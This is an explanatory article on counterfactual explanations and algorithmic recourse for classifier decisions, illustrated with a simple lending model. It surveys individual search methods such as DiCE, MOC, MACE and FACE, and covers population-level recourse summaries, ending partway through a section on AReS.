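# Counterfactual explanations of model decisions, and summaries of recourse for whole populations

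## What a counterfactual explanation says

A counterfactual explanation describes how a person's data would have to differ for a model to reach another decision about them. The model is usually a classifier, a program that has learned from past records to sort cases into categories such as "approve" and "refuse". Modern classifiers may combine their inputs through millions of internal values, which no applicant could follow. A counterfactual explanation gives only the facts about the person that would have to be different and the values they would need. For example, it might tell an applicant that the bank would have approved their loan if they had earned $40,000 instead of $30,000. The idea took its present form in 2017. Since 2020, researchers have also built summaries that cover everyone a model turns down, so that its owner can examine the model before using it.

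Consider a lender whose model uses two numbers, an applicant's yearly income and their savings, both in units of $10,000. The model approves an application if

2 × income + savings ≥ 10

Applicant A has an income of 3 and savings of 2, scores 8, and is refused for being 2 points short. Each extra unit of income adds two points and each extra unit of savings adds one, so A could close the gap with more income, more savings, or some of both. A counterfactual explanation normally gives the smallest sufficient change, and which change is smallest depends on how one measures size.

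One option is to add up the absolute changes (the L1 or Manhattan distance). The smallest change is then one more unit of income, or $10,000, because income closes the gap twice as fast as savings. Another option is the straight-line distance (L2 or Euclidean). The shortest path to the approval line meets it at a right angle, which here means raising income by 0.8 units and savings by 0.4. Its length is about 0.89, compared with 1 for raising income alone. So for the same model and applicant, the correct answer is $10,000 more income under the first measure, and $8,000 more income with $4,000 more savings under the second.

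The scale of each feature matters as much as the formula. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, suggested dividing the change in each feature by its median absolute deviation, roughly how far a typical person in the data is from the median, before adding the changes up. Suppose the lender's typical applicant is $10,000 from the median income and $40,000 from the median savings. Another $10,000 of income then counts as 1 and another $20,000 of savings counts as 0.5, so the smallest change for applicant A becomes saving another $20,000.

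Wachter and colleagues used data about law students to show how much the choice of distance measure can change a counterfactual explanation. They trained a small neural network to predict first-year grades from race, earlier grade-point average and entrance-exam score, then looked for changes that would bring each student's prediction to the average. One student had a grade-point average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3. Unscaled squared straight-line distance gave a counterfactual with a grade-point average of 8.4, on a scale that normally ends near 4, and an exam score of 20.6. Scaling each feature by its standard deviation gave 2.9 and 34.1. The measure they recommended kept the grade-point average at 2.7 and raised the exam score to 34.9.

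Scaling of this kind removes absurd results, but it reflects the spread of the data, which may not match how hard a change is for a person to make. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) imagines two lenders with different training data. Scaling makes a year in the same job equivalent to $5,000 of income for one lender and $10,000 for the other. The two could give the same applicant different explanations, and nothing in either dataset would show which was better.

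### The general definition

Write x for the person's data, x′ for an altered version of it, f for the model and d for the chosen distance. The counterfactual is the solution to this problem:

minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = the desired decision and x′ ∈ P

P is the set of inputs the method allows. *A Survey of Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Barthe and colleagues, 2022) uses P for the inputs that are plausible given the training data, and a method can narrow it further by allowing only changes the person can make. For applicant A, x is (3, 2), and P might contain all non-negative incomes and savings. If distance is measured as the sum of absolute changes, x′ is (4, 2). The explanation states the difference between x and x′. The problem can have several equally good solutions, or none if P is too narrow.

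The standard definition of a counterfactual is still the "closest" alternative input with a different outcome. Amgoud and Cooper (2026) describe counterfactuals this way in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, and observe that methods differ in how they define closeness.

### Five qualities

Researchers judge counterfactuals by several qualities, and these can conflict. Four possible changes for applicant A illustrate the ones that are easy to count.

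| Change | New score | Sum of changes | Straight-line distance | Features changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income +0.9 | 9.8 (refused) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Income +1 | 10 (approved) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Income +0.8, savings +0.4 | 10 (approved) | 1.2 | 0.89 | 2 |
| Savings +2 | 10 (approved) | 2 | 2 | 1 |

*Validity* means that the change flips the decision. A raise of $9,000 does not. The other three changes do, by bringing the score exactly to the approval line. Validity here assumes that the rest of the person's data stays the same. An income of 4 is enough for applicant A, but someone with the same income and no savings scores 8, which is too low. Amgoud and Cooper distinguish weak validity, where the new values flip the decision for this person, from strong validity, where they do so whatever the other features are. For this lender an income of 5 is strongly valid, because savings cannot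 fall below zero. Amgoud and Cooper prove that no method can guarantee, for every classifier and every input, a strongly valid explanation made up entirely of new values. They place nearly all existing methods in one family, which guarantees only weak validity.

*Proximity* is closeness to the original input under the chosen distance. A proximity figure means little without the distance used to compute it. In the table, income +1 is closer to the original than the mixed change under one distance but farther under the other.

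*Sparsity* refers to how few features change. Wachter and colleagues chose to minimise a sum of absolute changes partly because this tends to produce short explanations, which are easier to communicate. Karimi and colleagues note that researchers do not all agree that fewer changes are better. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han, 2020) sets a related requirement that an explanation be irreducible, meaning that no part of the change would have sufficed alone. The mixed change passes this test. Applicant A scores 9.6 with only the extra $8,000 of income and 8.4 with only the extra $4,000 of savings, and neither score is enough.

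*Plausibility* is how closely a counterfactual resembles real data. The lender's formula would approve a person with no income and $100,000 in savings, which is rare, and a person with an income of 6 and savings of minus 2, which is impossible. Karimi and colleagues find three ways in the literature to rule out such cases: keeping every feature within its permitted range, staying where the data are dense, or requiring the counterfactual to match or lie near an actual record or a typical example.

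However, filtering can hide a model's faults. Altmeyer (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourse for Trustworthy AI*, argues that a narrow focus on plausibility can mislead people into trusting untrustworthy models. The lender in the example probably should know that its model approves people who earn nothing, but a method that returned only ordinary-looking profiles would never reveal this.

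*Actionability* is whether the person can make the change. If applicant A works on a fixed public pay scale, income +1 is valid and close but useless as advice, and the smallest remaining change is to save another $20,000. *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2018) separates immutable features, such as age, from conditionally immutable ones, such as holding a doctorate, which a person can gain but not lose. Karimi and colleagues add features that a person can change only indirectly, such as a credit score, which changes when the person pays debts regularly.

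It is easy to confuse plausible counterfactuals with actionable ones. Karimi and colleagues describe a doctoral student from the Middle East who cannot get a United States visa to attend a conference. Students with the same field and academic record but another birthplace may well receive visas, so a counterfactual with a different birthplace is plausible, but the student cannot act on it because a birthplace cannot be changed.

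SHAP and LIME, two widely used explanation methods, give each feature a weight for its part in one prediction. These weights might show that income and loan amount mattered most in a refusal, but, as Fernández-Loría and colleagues point out, they don't show whether changing either or both would have led to approval. A plain counterfactual lists changes that would have led to approval, but not how much each one contributes. Meulemeester, De Oliveira and Martens (2023) try to fill this gap in *Calculating and Visualizing Counterfactual Feature Importance Values*.

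### Explaining a decision and advising on the next one

"With an income of $40,000 you would have received the loan" is a claim about a past decision. The advice "Earn $10,000 more and apply again" works only if the lender is still using the same model when applicant A returns, and if A can earn more without making another of the model's inputs less favorable. A new job, for example, would reset A's time with one employer, which the model might also use.

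Karimi and colleagues express the difference as two questions. The first is "What profile would have led to receiving the loan?" and the second is which actions would have produced that profile. Anyone who can query the model can answer the first, but answering the second also requires knowledge of the person and of the world outside the model.

The second question is about recourse, which Ustun and colleagues define as a person's ability to obtain a desired outcome from a fixed model. The corresponding problem is much like the earlier one, but it minimises the cost of an action over the actions open to the person. Cost need not match distance. The distance between two profiles is usually the same in both directions, but saving $10,000 is much harder than spending it.

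A person can therefore have an explanation and no recourse. If the lender also refused everyone under 21, "had you been 21" would be a correct explanation for a 20-year-old, who could only wait. If the optimization problem that Ustun and colleagues pose has no solution for some person, the model offers that person no recourse, provided that the problem's limits on possible actions are right.

The two aims also require different facts. Barocas and colleagues contrast guidance with justification, which is closer to the statements of reasons that United States credit law requires lenders to send. Guidance should include the features that are easiest to change, while a justification should include those that weighed most heavily, especially the ones beyond the person's control. An explanation that lists only easy changes might hide that a decision depended largely on race, and leave the applicant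 believing they could have controlled the outcome. This is a serious objection to giving people only counterfactual explanations, but it is weaker when the lender also gives a justification.

### Where the idea came from

Before the term "counterfactual explanation" came into use, data mining researchers had worked on "inverse classification", the search for the smallest change that moves a case into a preferred class, and on extracting profitable actions from a company's classifiers. In 2014 David Martens and Foster Provost explained document classifications by finding words whose removal would change the label, for instance so that a web page no longer counted as "adult". Fernández-Loría and colleagues, who include Provost, call this the first counterfactual framework for explaining decisions, as far as they know. Wachter and colleagues had judged that the method would not extend easily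 beyond removing words, but Fernández-Loría and colleagues reject this as a misunderstanding.

A version close to the present one appeared in June 2017 in *Interpretable Predictions of Tree-based Ensembles via Actionable Feature Tweaking*, by Tolomei, Silvestri and colleagues, who studied advertisements on a Yahoo network. Their classifier was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. It separated low-quality from high-quality ads, with the dividing line at an average stay of about 62.5 seconds on the advertiser's page. For each low-quality ad, they looked for the smallest change that would reverse the prediction, measuring size in several ways, including the share of features changed and the straight-line distance. The model used an ad's past performance, but the recommendations left it out because advertisers can't alter it. Depending on one setting of the method,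 they found a change for between 58.5% and 77.4% of the ads.

This work already had a desired outcome, a cost function to minimise and a limit on what could change. Its users were advertisers who wanted to improve a product. Later in 2017, Wachter and colleagues started instead from the person affected by a decision. They were responding to a dispute over whether European data-protection law gives people a right to an explanation. They proposed that organisations provide counterfactuals on request, regardless of what the law required and whether the decision was good or bad for the person. In their example, a lender refuses a loan to someone with an income of £30,000 but would have offered it at £45,000. They took the idea of the "closest possible world" from philosophy and used standard optimisation methods to find it.

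They gave three purposes for such statements. The first is to help the person understand the reason for the decision. Applicant A learns that, given their current savings, an income of $30,000 was too low and $40,000 would have been enough.

The second purpose is to give grounds for contesting the decision. Suppose that A earns $42,000 but the lender has an old figure on file. The explanation shows A which record to check. Without it, a person who suspects an error may have to check everything the organisation holds about them. A only has to have the record corrected, so the difficulties of acting on the advice do not arise.

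The third is to show what the person could change to get a different result later. Wachter and colleagues were more guarded about this. They noted that deliberately changing one feature may unexpectedly change others, and that the guidance holds only while the model stays much the same or the organisation agrees to honour it for a set period. They also recommended offering several different counterfactuals, because the nearest one may depend on a fact the person cannot change.

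An adversarial perturbation is a tiny alteration to an input, typically an image, that makes a classifier mislabel it. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that, with the right distance measure, finding the smallest such alteration is the same problem as finding a counterfactual. A person can hardly see the difference in the altered images, but they seem to fall slightly outside the range of real ones. Wachter and colleagues took this as a reminder that a counterfactual has to describe a *possible* world as well as a close one.

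### From one refusal to all of them

Wachter and colleagues also said that explanations of single decisions do not supply the statistical evidence needed to judge a model's fairness. For example, they print law-school results for five students, two black and three white. Under the recommended distance, the explanations for both black students include a change of race to white. The explanations for the white students never mention race, so anyone who read only those three could wrongly conclude that race played no part in the predictions.

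The owner of a model has a similar problem on a larger scale. A lender that knows applicant A needs $10,000 more income learns little about the other people it refuses. One may be $1,000 short. Another, with an income of 1 and no savings, scores 2 and would need to earn five times as much. If applicants of the second kind came mainly from one ethnic group or region, the lender would have reason to reconsider the model, but reading thousands of separate explanations is a poor way to discover such a pattern.

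Ustun and colleagues proposed checking recourse across a sample of the population that a model will serve, while its owner is still developing or buying it. The check measures whether each refused person has any way to obtain approval, and how hard it would be. A model might give everyone a way to obtain approval but make it unrealistic for some, for example by requiring someone to raise their income from $50,000 to $1 million. Making the approval threshold stricter can also remove some people's recourse.

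Such a check produces figures for a population, but not a description that a manager or regulator could read. Rawal and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Beyond Individualized Recourse*, argued that existing methods could help people once a model was in use, but could not help decision makers judge whether to use it. They proposed a short set of rules describing recourse for everyone the model refuses. The model's owner could then see, for instance, whether applicants of different races would have to make different changes to be approved.

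## How methods find a counterfactual for one decision

The lender's formula is simple enough to work out the smallest change for applicant A by hand. Most models have more inputs and can't be solved this way, so a program has to search for an altered profile that the model approves. The search method depends on how much access the program has to the model. The lender's own staff can read every number in the model, while an outside auditor may only be able to submit made-up applications and see the results.

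### Levels of access

In their survey, Karimi and colleagues distinguish four levels of access to a model. The table shows what each level would reveal about applicant A, whose income is 3 and savings are 2, in units of $10,000.

| Access | What the program gets for applicant A | How it can search |
|---|---|---|
| Decision only | Refused | Trial and error |
| Score or probability | 8, where approval needs 10 | Trial and error that favours near misses |
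| Gradient | The score rises by 2 per unit of income and by 1 per unit of savings | Small steps in the direction that helps most |
| Full model | 2 × income + savings ≥ 10 | Exact calculation |

Some methods also need the training data or similar records. The survey points out that a company is unlikely to give a third party its data, its model's parameters or even unlimited queries. So a method that needs only the model's decisions can still be impractical for an outsider if it needs 100,000 of them.

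Researchers often call their methods "model-agnostic", but they use the term in different ways. Lucic and Haned (2019), in *FOCUS*, use it for methods that only query the model, treating it as a black box. In this strict sense, the random and genetic searches described below are model-agnostic, and so are most of the searches that start from real records. Karimi, Barthe and colleagues (2019), in *Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decisions*, use it for a method that handles many types of model but must first translate the whole model into logic. *Algorithmic Recourse of In-Context Learning for Tabular Data* (2026) applies the term to DiCE, a widely used method, and says in the same passage that DiCE typically relies on gradients. Anyone choosing a method therefore can't rely on the label to learn what access to the model it needs.

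### Following the gradient

Wachter and colleagues turned the search into the minimisation of a single number, the loss:

λ × (f(x′) − target)² + Σₖ |x′ₖ − xₖ| / MADₖ

The first term penalises a score that misses the target. The second is the distance they recommended, which scales each change by the feature's median absolute deviation (MAD). The weight λ (lambda) sets how much a miss counts relative to distance.

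Suppose that income and savings both have a median absolute deviation of 1 and that the target score is 10. The best change again uses income alone. If A's income rises by t, the score becomes 8 + 2t and the loss is

λ(2t − 2)² + t = 4λ(t − 1)² + t

This is smallest where its slope, 8λ(t − 1) + 1, equals zero, so the best change is t = 1 − 1/(8λ).

| λ | Best rise in income | New score |
|---|---|---|
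| 0.125 | 0 | 8 (refused) |
| 1 | 0.875 | 9.75 (refused) |
| 10 | 0.9875 | 9.975 (refused) |
| 100 | 0.99875 | 9.9975 (refused) |

With a small λ, the best solution is to leave A's profile unchanged and accept the penalty. A larger λ brings the solution closer to the line, so Wachter and colleagues solve the problem repeatedly, raising λ until the score is close enough to the target. In this example, the score stays just short of approval however large λ becomes, because the target lies exactly on the approval line. A program can avoid this by aiming slightly past the line. With a target of 10.1, λ = 2.5 already gives a rise of exactly 1.

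No formula gives the best change for a neural network, so the program uses gradient descent. It starts from some profile, calculates which small change would reduce the loss fastest, makes that change and repeats. The loss may have several local minima, and the program stops at whichever one it reaches. Wachter and colleagues start from several random profiles and keep the best result. The other results can serve as alternative explanations.

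Categorical features cause another problem, because gradient descent treats every feature as continuous. In their law-school example, where race was coded 0 or 1, an early run proposed a race of −1 for one student. They fixed this by running the search once with race set to 0 and once with it set to 1, then taking the closer answer. This is easy for one feature with two values, but the number of runs multiplies with each additional categorical feature. Each step of the descent takes little computation, since it needs only one gradient, but the method doesn't guarantee that it will find a counterfactual or that the one it finds is the nearest.

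Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, extended the loss so that one search returns several different counterfactuals. Their method is DiCE. For k counterfactuals, it minimises

average prediction penalty + λ₁ × average distance from x − λ₂ × det(K)

K is a table with one row and one column per counterfactual. Each entry is 1/(1 + distance between the row's counterfactual and the column's), so it equals 1 when the two are identical and shrinks as they move apart. The determinant, det(K), is a single number computed from the table, and it is close to 0 when two of the counterfactuals are nearly identical. With only two counterfactuals, it equals 1 minus the square of the entry for that pair.

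Suppose applicant A receives two suggestions, $10,000 more income or $20,000 more savings. DiCE averages the differences over the features, so the distance between the two profiles is (1 + 2)/2 = 1.5. The shared entry is 1/2.5 = 0.4 and the determinant is 0.84. If the second suggestion were $11,000 more income, the determinant would be about 0.09. DiCE subtracts the determinant from the loss, which favors the first pair. Mothilal and colleagues set λ₁ to 0.5 and λ₂ to 1 after trying a grid of values.

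DiCE also replaces the squared penalty with a hinge loss. The squared penalty pulls the prediction all the way to the target, which can force needlessly large changes if the target is a probability of 1. The hinge loss falls to zero once the model's raw output is a fixed margin past the boundary, equivalent to a probability of about 0.73. The margin makes the search less likely to stop short, but it can also make the search overshoot. If the raw output were the lender's score minus 10, a single counterfactual for A would raise income by 1.5 when 1 is enough.

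The search runs for at most 5,000 steps. An optional repair stage then restores the original values of numerical features that changed only slightly, as long as the decision stays favourable. Nearly all the counterfactuals were valid on four datasets about income, credit and bail, even when Mothilal and colleagues requested ten per person. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) ran DiCE with its default weights and found average validity of 96% or more on three datasets, but on hospital triage data the average fell from 99% to 68% across five settings.

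A valid counterfactual can also give advice that makes no sense. For a single 22-year-old woman with a high-school education in the income data, one of DiCE's suggestions for earning over $50,000 was to become a married 65-year-old man with a master's degree. Users can prevent this by listing which features may change and the range allowed for each, but they have to think of doing so. *Diversified and Perceptible Counterfactual Examples Leveraging Expert Knowledge* (2026) still starts from DiCE's definition of a diverse set.

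Gradient descent fails on decision trees because a tree's output stays constant until a feature crosses a threshold and then jumps, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and gives no direction. FOCUS, the method of Lucic and Haned, replaces each threshold with a smooth S-shaped curve. If a tree splits at an income of 4, an income of 3.9 now counts partly towards both branches, and the gradient shows that a little more income would help. FOCUS takes its gradient from this smoothed copy but checks the decision on the original model. A steeper curve copies the trees more faithfully but brings back the flat stretches where the gradient is close to zero. Lucic and Haned report finding a counterfactual for every case in their data, but they had no proof that any of them was the nearest. Their method also needs the structure of every tree.

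### Searching with queries alone

Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Classification for Comparison-based Interpretability in Machine Learning*, assumed much less. Their user sees only decisions and has no data except the case in question. Their method, growing spheres, has four steps:

1. Draw random points in a small ball around the person's profile and query the model on each.
2. If any point gets the desired decision, a closer one may exist, so halve the ball and try again until none does.
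3. Draw points in a thin shell around the ball, then in the next shell out, until the desired decision appears. Keep the closest point that has it.
4. Restore the least-changed feature to its original value, then the next, and stop just before the decision would revert.

For applicant A, the nearest point on the approval line is 0.89 units away, so a search with shells 0.1 units thick would reach it in about the ninth shell. Laugel and colleagues drew 10,000 points per shell in their experiments. At that rate, this search would take about 90,000 queries for a model with two inputs. The closest approved point would have an income of about 3.8 and savings of about 2.4. In step 4, the program would test restoring the original savings and stop because the score would drop to 9.6.

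The result is valid, but it doesn't minimize the method's own cost function. Laugel and colleagues define cost as the straight-line distance plus a penalty of 1 for each changed feature. The two-feature change has a cost of 0.89 + 2 = 2.89, while raising income by a full unit has a cost of 1 + 1 = 2. Growing spheres misses the lower-cost option because it searches by distance first and considers the number of changed features only afterwards. Laugel and colleagues call the method a heuristic, meaning that it usually gives a reasonable answer but doesn't guarantee the best one.

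They tested it on 39,644 news articles, using a random forest with 58 features to predict whether each would get more than 1,400 shares. For one article that the model classified as unpopular, the explanation changed only two features. The least popular article that this one referred to needed 2,016 more shares, and a measure of this article's keyword popularity had to rise by 913. No explanation in the test set changed more than 17 features, and 80% changed nine or fewer.

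On images of handwritten digits, the method altered eights until the classifier labeled them nines, and nines until it labeled them eights. A person would still have read at least one of the altered nines as a noisy nine. Laugel and colleagues had expected this, because they wanted to learn about the classifier, not about real digits. But this freedom to produce unrealistic examples is a drawback when advising an applicant. The original method also cannot exclude particular features, an option they left for later work.

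Random search also wastes information when the model returns a score, since a candidate that scores 9.9 deserves more attention than one that scores 5. Dandl, Molnar and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Objective Counterfactual Explanations*, make use of this in a method called MOC. They argue that nobody can know in advance how to weigh closeness against sparsity or plausibility, so a single loss with fixed weights settles the matter arbitrarily. MOC keeps four measures separate:

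- how far the prediction is from the desired range
- the average change per feature, scaled to the feature's range
- the number of features changed
- the distance to the nearest real record

MOC searches with a genetic algorithm, which imitates breeding and selection. It starts with a population of altered profiles, then repeatedly combines the features of good ones, makes random changes and keeps the best. One profile dominates another if it is at least as good on all four measures and better on at least one. MOC returns the profiles that no other dominates, known as the Pareto set. To keep the set varied, selection also favours profiles whose feature values differ from the rest.

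The four changes for applicant A in the earlier table illustrate this. If incomes and savings have the same range and all the profiles are equally plausible, saving another $20,000 is excluded from the set, because raising income by $10,000 also changes one feature, and by less. Raising income by $9,000 stays in the set, even though the lender would still refuse the applicant, because no approved profile is as close to the original.

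Incomplete answers of this kind are common. Dandl and colleagues tried MOC on a 22-year-old woman who wanted to borrow 5,951 over 48 months. The model gave her a 0.41 probability of being a good risk, and the target was at least 0.5. MOC found 136 profiles, but only 82 reached the target, even with an option switched on that penalises profiles below it. All 82 shortened the loan, and 86% changed the amount borrowed. The researchers summarised the set in charts because no applicant would read 82 suggestions.

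MOC lets the user freeze features such as country of birth and set limits on the others. It resets any value beyond a limit to that limit, so its answers always satisfy these constraints. Every new profile requires a query, and more rounds generally give better results. When the search ends, the user doesn't know whether a closer counterfactual exists.

### Exact solutions

A program with access to the whole model can sometimes prove that its answer is the best possible. The simplest case is a linear model, such as the lender's, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Ustun and colleagues solve this case with integer programming, a standard technique for choosing the best combination from a list of options.

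The program first lists the changes the person could make to each feature. Suppose applicant A's pay scale allows at most $5,000 more income, and A could save up to another $20,000 in steps of $5,000. The solver picks one option per feature so that the score reaches 10 at the lowest total cost. It avoids testing every combination by discarding whole groups that cannot beat the best one found so far. If cost is the sum of the changes, the answer is $5,000 more income and $10,000 more savings. If A could save only another $5,000, the best possible score would be 9.5, and the solver would prove that A has no recourse, which a random search could not do.

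The proof applies only to the listed options. With steps of $5,000, a person who needs $6,000 will be told $10,000. The result also depends on how cost is measured. Ustun and colleagues proposed a measure based on percentiles, the share of people with lower values. Under this measure, cost depends on the proportion by which a change shrinks the group above the person. A move from the 50th to the 55th percentile reduces that group from 50% of the population to 45%. A move from the 90th to the 95th cuts it in half, so its cost is much higher.

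Limits on actions also became an explicit part of the search with this approach. A limit can keep a feature fixed, let it move in only one direction, or depend on more than one fact. In examples from the survey by Karimi and colleagues, someone cannot apply for credit while on a temporary visa, and a patient can have heart surgery only after their blood pressure is under control. An exact solver can treat all of these limits as conditions that the answer must meet.

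Lucic and Haned object that developers usually write the conditions without knowing what each person can do. Like Barocas and colleagues, they worry that leaving out features such as age hides the model's dependence on them. They prefer to show a range of counterfactuals and let people choose, which is more suitable for someone who wants to understand a decision than for someone who wants advice.

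Finding the nearest counterfactual is harder for models that aren't linear. For neural networks and ensembles of trees it is NP-hard, according to the survey, so no known method is fast in every case. Karimi and colleagues nevertheless obtain exact answers for such models with MACE, which uses tools developed for proving programs correct. MACE rewrites the model as a logical formula. In a decision tree, each path from the top to a final decision becomes one clause, such as "if income is above 4 and savings are above 1, then approve". In a neural network, each unit becomes a small equation with a condition attached. A solver then either finds values that make the formula true or proves that there are none.

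MACE asks the solver whether an approved profile exists within a certain distance of the original, then keeps narrowing the distance. If incomes and savings both range from 0 to 10, MACE can measure distance as the average change divided by 10. The nearest counterfactual for applicant A, one more unit of income, is then at a distance of 0.05. The search would go like this:

| Distance tested | Equivalent rise in income | Is there an approved profile? |
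|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | Yes |
| 0.25 | 5 | Yes |
| 0.125 | 2.5 | Yes |
| 0.0625 | 1.25 | Yes |
| 0.03125 | 0.625 | No |

After five tests, the nearest counterfactual must lie between the last two distances. Each further test halves the interval, so 17 are enough to narrow it to 0.00001, which is about $2 of income here. Every "no" is a proof, so MACE also returns a distance within which no counterfactual exists. It finds a counterfactual for every person who has one, and it can find alternatives by adding a condition that excludes the counterfactuals it has already found.

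Comparing seventeen tests with 90,000 queries is misleading because each test is a logic problem that may take very long to solve. Parmentier and Vidal (2021), in *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations in Tree Ensembles*, note that the published experiments on MACE covered three datasets with no more than 14 features.

Parmentier and Vidal used integer programming and considered only ensembles of trees. The difficulty is that the paths through different trees must agree. An applicant's income cannot be above 4 in one tree and below 3 in another. Earlier formulations needed a yes-or-no variable for every final node of every tree and for every possible level of a feature. Parmentier and Vidal need only one for each depth in a tree, to record whether the profile goes left or right there. The remaining variables can be continuous, which solvers handle much more easily, and a theorem shows that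 they still come out as whole numbers where they should.

With this formulation, they found optimal counterfactuals within seconds for ensembles of hundreds of trees and data with more than 50 features. They could also require counterfactuals to be plausible by adding an isolation forest to the problem. An isolation forest is a set of trees that split the data at random, so unusual records end up alone after a few splits. The solver rejects profiles that the forest would isolate after too few splits.

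Another reason to prefer exact methods, according to Parmentier and Vidal, is that a heuristic can give the same person different answers depending on where it starts. An applicant who receives two different explanations for one refusal has good reason to doubt both. An exact method avoids this unless several counterfactuals are equally close. But its answer is only as good as the distance measure, and a lender with a very large neural network may have no exact method available.

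### Starting from real records

The methods so far make up a profile and may then check it against the data. Other methods start from the data. The simplest searches the records for the nearest person with the desired decision and presents that person's profile. It needs one query per record and cannot propose an impossible profile, assuming the records are correct. But the nearest real person may be far away and differ in many features at once.

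NICE, short for "nearest instance counterfactual explanations", is designed to shorten such answers. It is one of three methods in an R package documented in *Counterfactual Explanations* (2023). NICE finds the nearest record with the desired decision and copies its values into the person's record one feature at a time, starting with the most useful, until the decision changes. Suppose the nearest approved applicant has an income of 5 and savings of 3. Copying the income alone gives applicant A a score of 12, so the program stops and suggests $20,000 more income.

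This takes few queries and always produces a valid answer if the data contain at least one approved person, since in the worst case NICE copies that person's whole record. The suggestion is still twice what A needs, because NICE only copies values and never tries any in between. A partly copied profile may also be a combination of values that nobody has.

A counterfactual may be close to the person and resemble real data, yet be separated from them by a region with no records. FACE, by Poyiadzi and colleagues, addresses this by building a network in which each record is a point and links join similar records. It then finds the shortest path along these links from the person to a record with the desired decision, using the same kind of algorithm that finds routes on a road map. The resulting counterfactual is a real record, connected to the person by small steps through other records.

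The route depends on how similar two records must be to be linked. A strict standard can break the network into pieces and leave some people with no route, while a loose one may allow links across the gaps that FACE is supposed to avoid. Every point on a route is a different person, so even a good route shows only that people exist at each stage, not that anyone has moved from one stage to the next.

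Other methods replace the records with a generative model trained on them. C-CHVAE, by Pawelczyk and colleagues, uses a variational autoencoder, which consists of two neural networks. The first compresses a record into a short list of numbers, or code, and the second rebuilds a record from a code. After training, most codes near that of a real record also produce realistic records. C-CHVAE takes the person's code, draws random codes around it in a widening area, rebuilds a profile from each and queries the classifier until one gets the desired decision. The search resembles growing spheres but takes place among codes. It needs only decisions from the classifier, but training the autoencoder requires data.

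A small change in the code can produce a large change in income or savings, so the nearest code may not give the nearest profile. Plausibility also depends on how well the autoencoder has learned the data. Karimi and colleagues report in their survey that these methods run quickly but fail to find counterfactuals for some people and have trouble with data that mix numbers and categories.

*FCx* (Markou, Kalogeraki and Gunopulos, 2026) is a recent example, designed to produce changes that are possible in real life. It trains an autoencoder to turn any profile directly into a counterfactual, so finding one for a new person takes a single pass and no search. The training loss has seven parts. Four are familiar: the decision must flip, the profile must stay close to the original, few features should change, and the codes should lie where the data are dense. A fifth keeps the codes well spread.

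The last two parts deal with relationships between features. One penalises breaches of rules that the user supplies, such as that age cannot fall or that a higher degree must come with a higher age. The other uses links between features that a separate algorithm has inferred from the data. FCx copies features such as race from the original profile instead of generating them.

FCx does most of its computation during training, before it produces any explanations. On a dataset of about 900,000 people, the version with the rule about age and education took about two and a half hours to train, with each of 25 passes through the data taking more than six minutes. On a law-school dataset, training took about three minutes. Training requires the classifier's gradients, so FCx is not strictly model-agnostic.

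Markou and colleagues' results do not support their claim that FCx guarantees feasibility. Every counterfactual in their tests flipped the decision, but only about 75% to 95% obeyed the rule being checked, depending on the dataset and the rule. The lowest figure came from census data on income, where the rule was that age must not fall, so about a quarter of the suggestions made the person younger.

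A penalty in a loss makes a counterfactual less likely to break a rule, while a condition in an integer program or a logic solver prevents it from doing so. For a simple rule, such as that age cannot decrease, FCx could replace any lower value with the original one, much as MOC does, and then query the classifier again. Some of the corrected profiles might no longer get the desired decision, and FCx would then have to search again for those people.

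## Summarising recourse for a population with rules and trees

The methods described so far give one answer per person, which is too much for a lender to read when it checks a whole model. Suppose the model refuses applicant A, who has an income of 3 and savings of 2, and a new applicant B, who has an income of 2 and the same savings. B scores 6 and is 4 points short of approval, while A is 2 points short. If cost is the rise in income, the lender could summarise their recourse in three ways:

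| Summary | Approved afterwards | Coverage | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income +1 for both | A | 50% | 1 |
| Income +2 for both | A and B | 100% | 2 |
| Income +1 for A, income +2 for B | A and B | 100% | 1.5 |

Coverage is the share of the affected population whose decision the summary flips. Telling both applicants to earn $10,000 more gets A approved but leaves B refused. Telling both to earn $20,000 more gets both approved, but A then has to earn $10,000 more than necessary. Giving each applicant a separate action solves this but makes the summary longer, and with thousands of refused applicants the list would be too long to be a summary. For a population, the problem is to find a few actions that have high coverage and require little change.

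Chatzis, Liartis and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Recourse Summaries via Bi-Objective Decision Tree Learning*, express this with two totals. A summary h assigns an action h(x) to each refused person x, and

C(h) = Σ c(h(x), x)

L(h) = Σ l(h(x), x)

Both sums run over the affected population. C adds up the cost of each person's action. l is 1 if the model still refuses the person after the action and 0 if it approves them, so L, the loss, counts the failures. For "income +1", C is 2 and L is 1. If a single action has to work for everyone, the person farthest from approval determines its size. An applicant with no income and no savings would need income +5, so A would be given that action too. Dividing people into more groups can only improve the best achievable totals, so a method needs a separate limit to keep its summary short.

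Running an individual method on every refused applicant and combining the results does not reliably summarise recourse. Averaging the changes can produce one that fails for some applicants. The average of A's and B's smallest changes, for example, is income +1.5, which brings B to only 9 points. Rawal and Lakkaraju averaged individual recourses within subgroups on data about bail decisions, and found the resulting summaries incorrect and misleading. Counting the most common changes is also unreliable. If a search with random starting points recommends higher income to one applicant and higher savings to an identical one, there will seem to be two kinds of applicant when there is only one. In *Global Counterfactual Explanations*, Ley, Mishra and Magazzeni (2022) add that individual counterfactuals already take a lot of computation, and doubt that combining large numbers of them would scale.

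### Two-level rules

Rawal and Lakkaraju's method, AReS (Actionable Recourse Summaries), searches for the summary directly. Each of its rules has three parts: a subgroup, a current state and a new state. For the lender, a summary might look like this:

If savings are 2:
- if income is 3, then change income to 4
- if income is 2, then change income to 4

The current and new states must name the same features, and at least one value must differ. One of Rawal and Lakkaraju's rules applies to men who are not foreign workers and who have missed payments and critical loans. In the new state, they still have missed payments but no critical loans.

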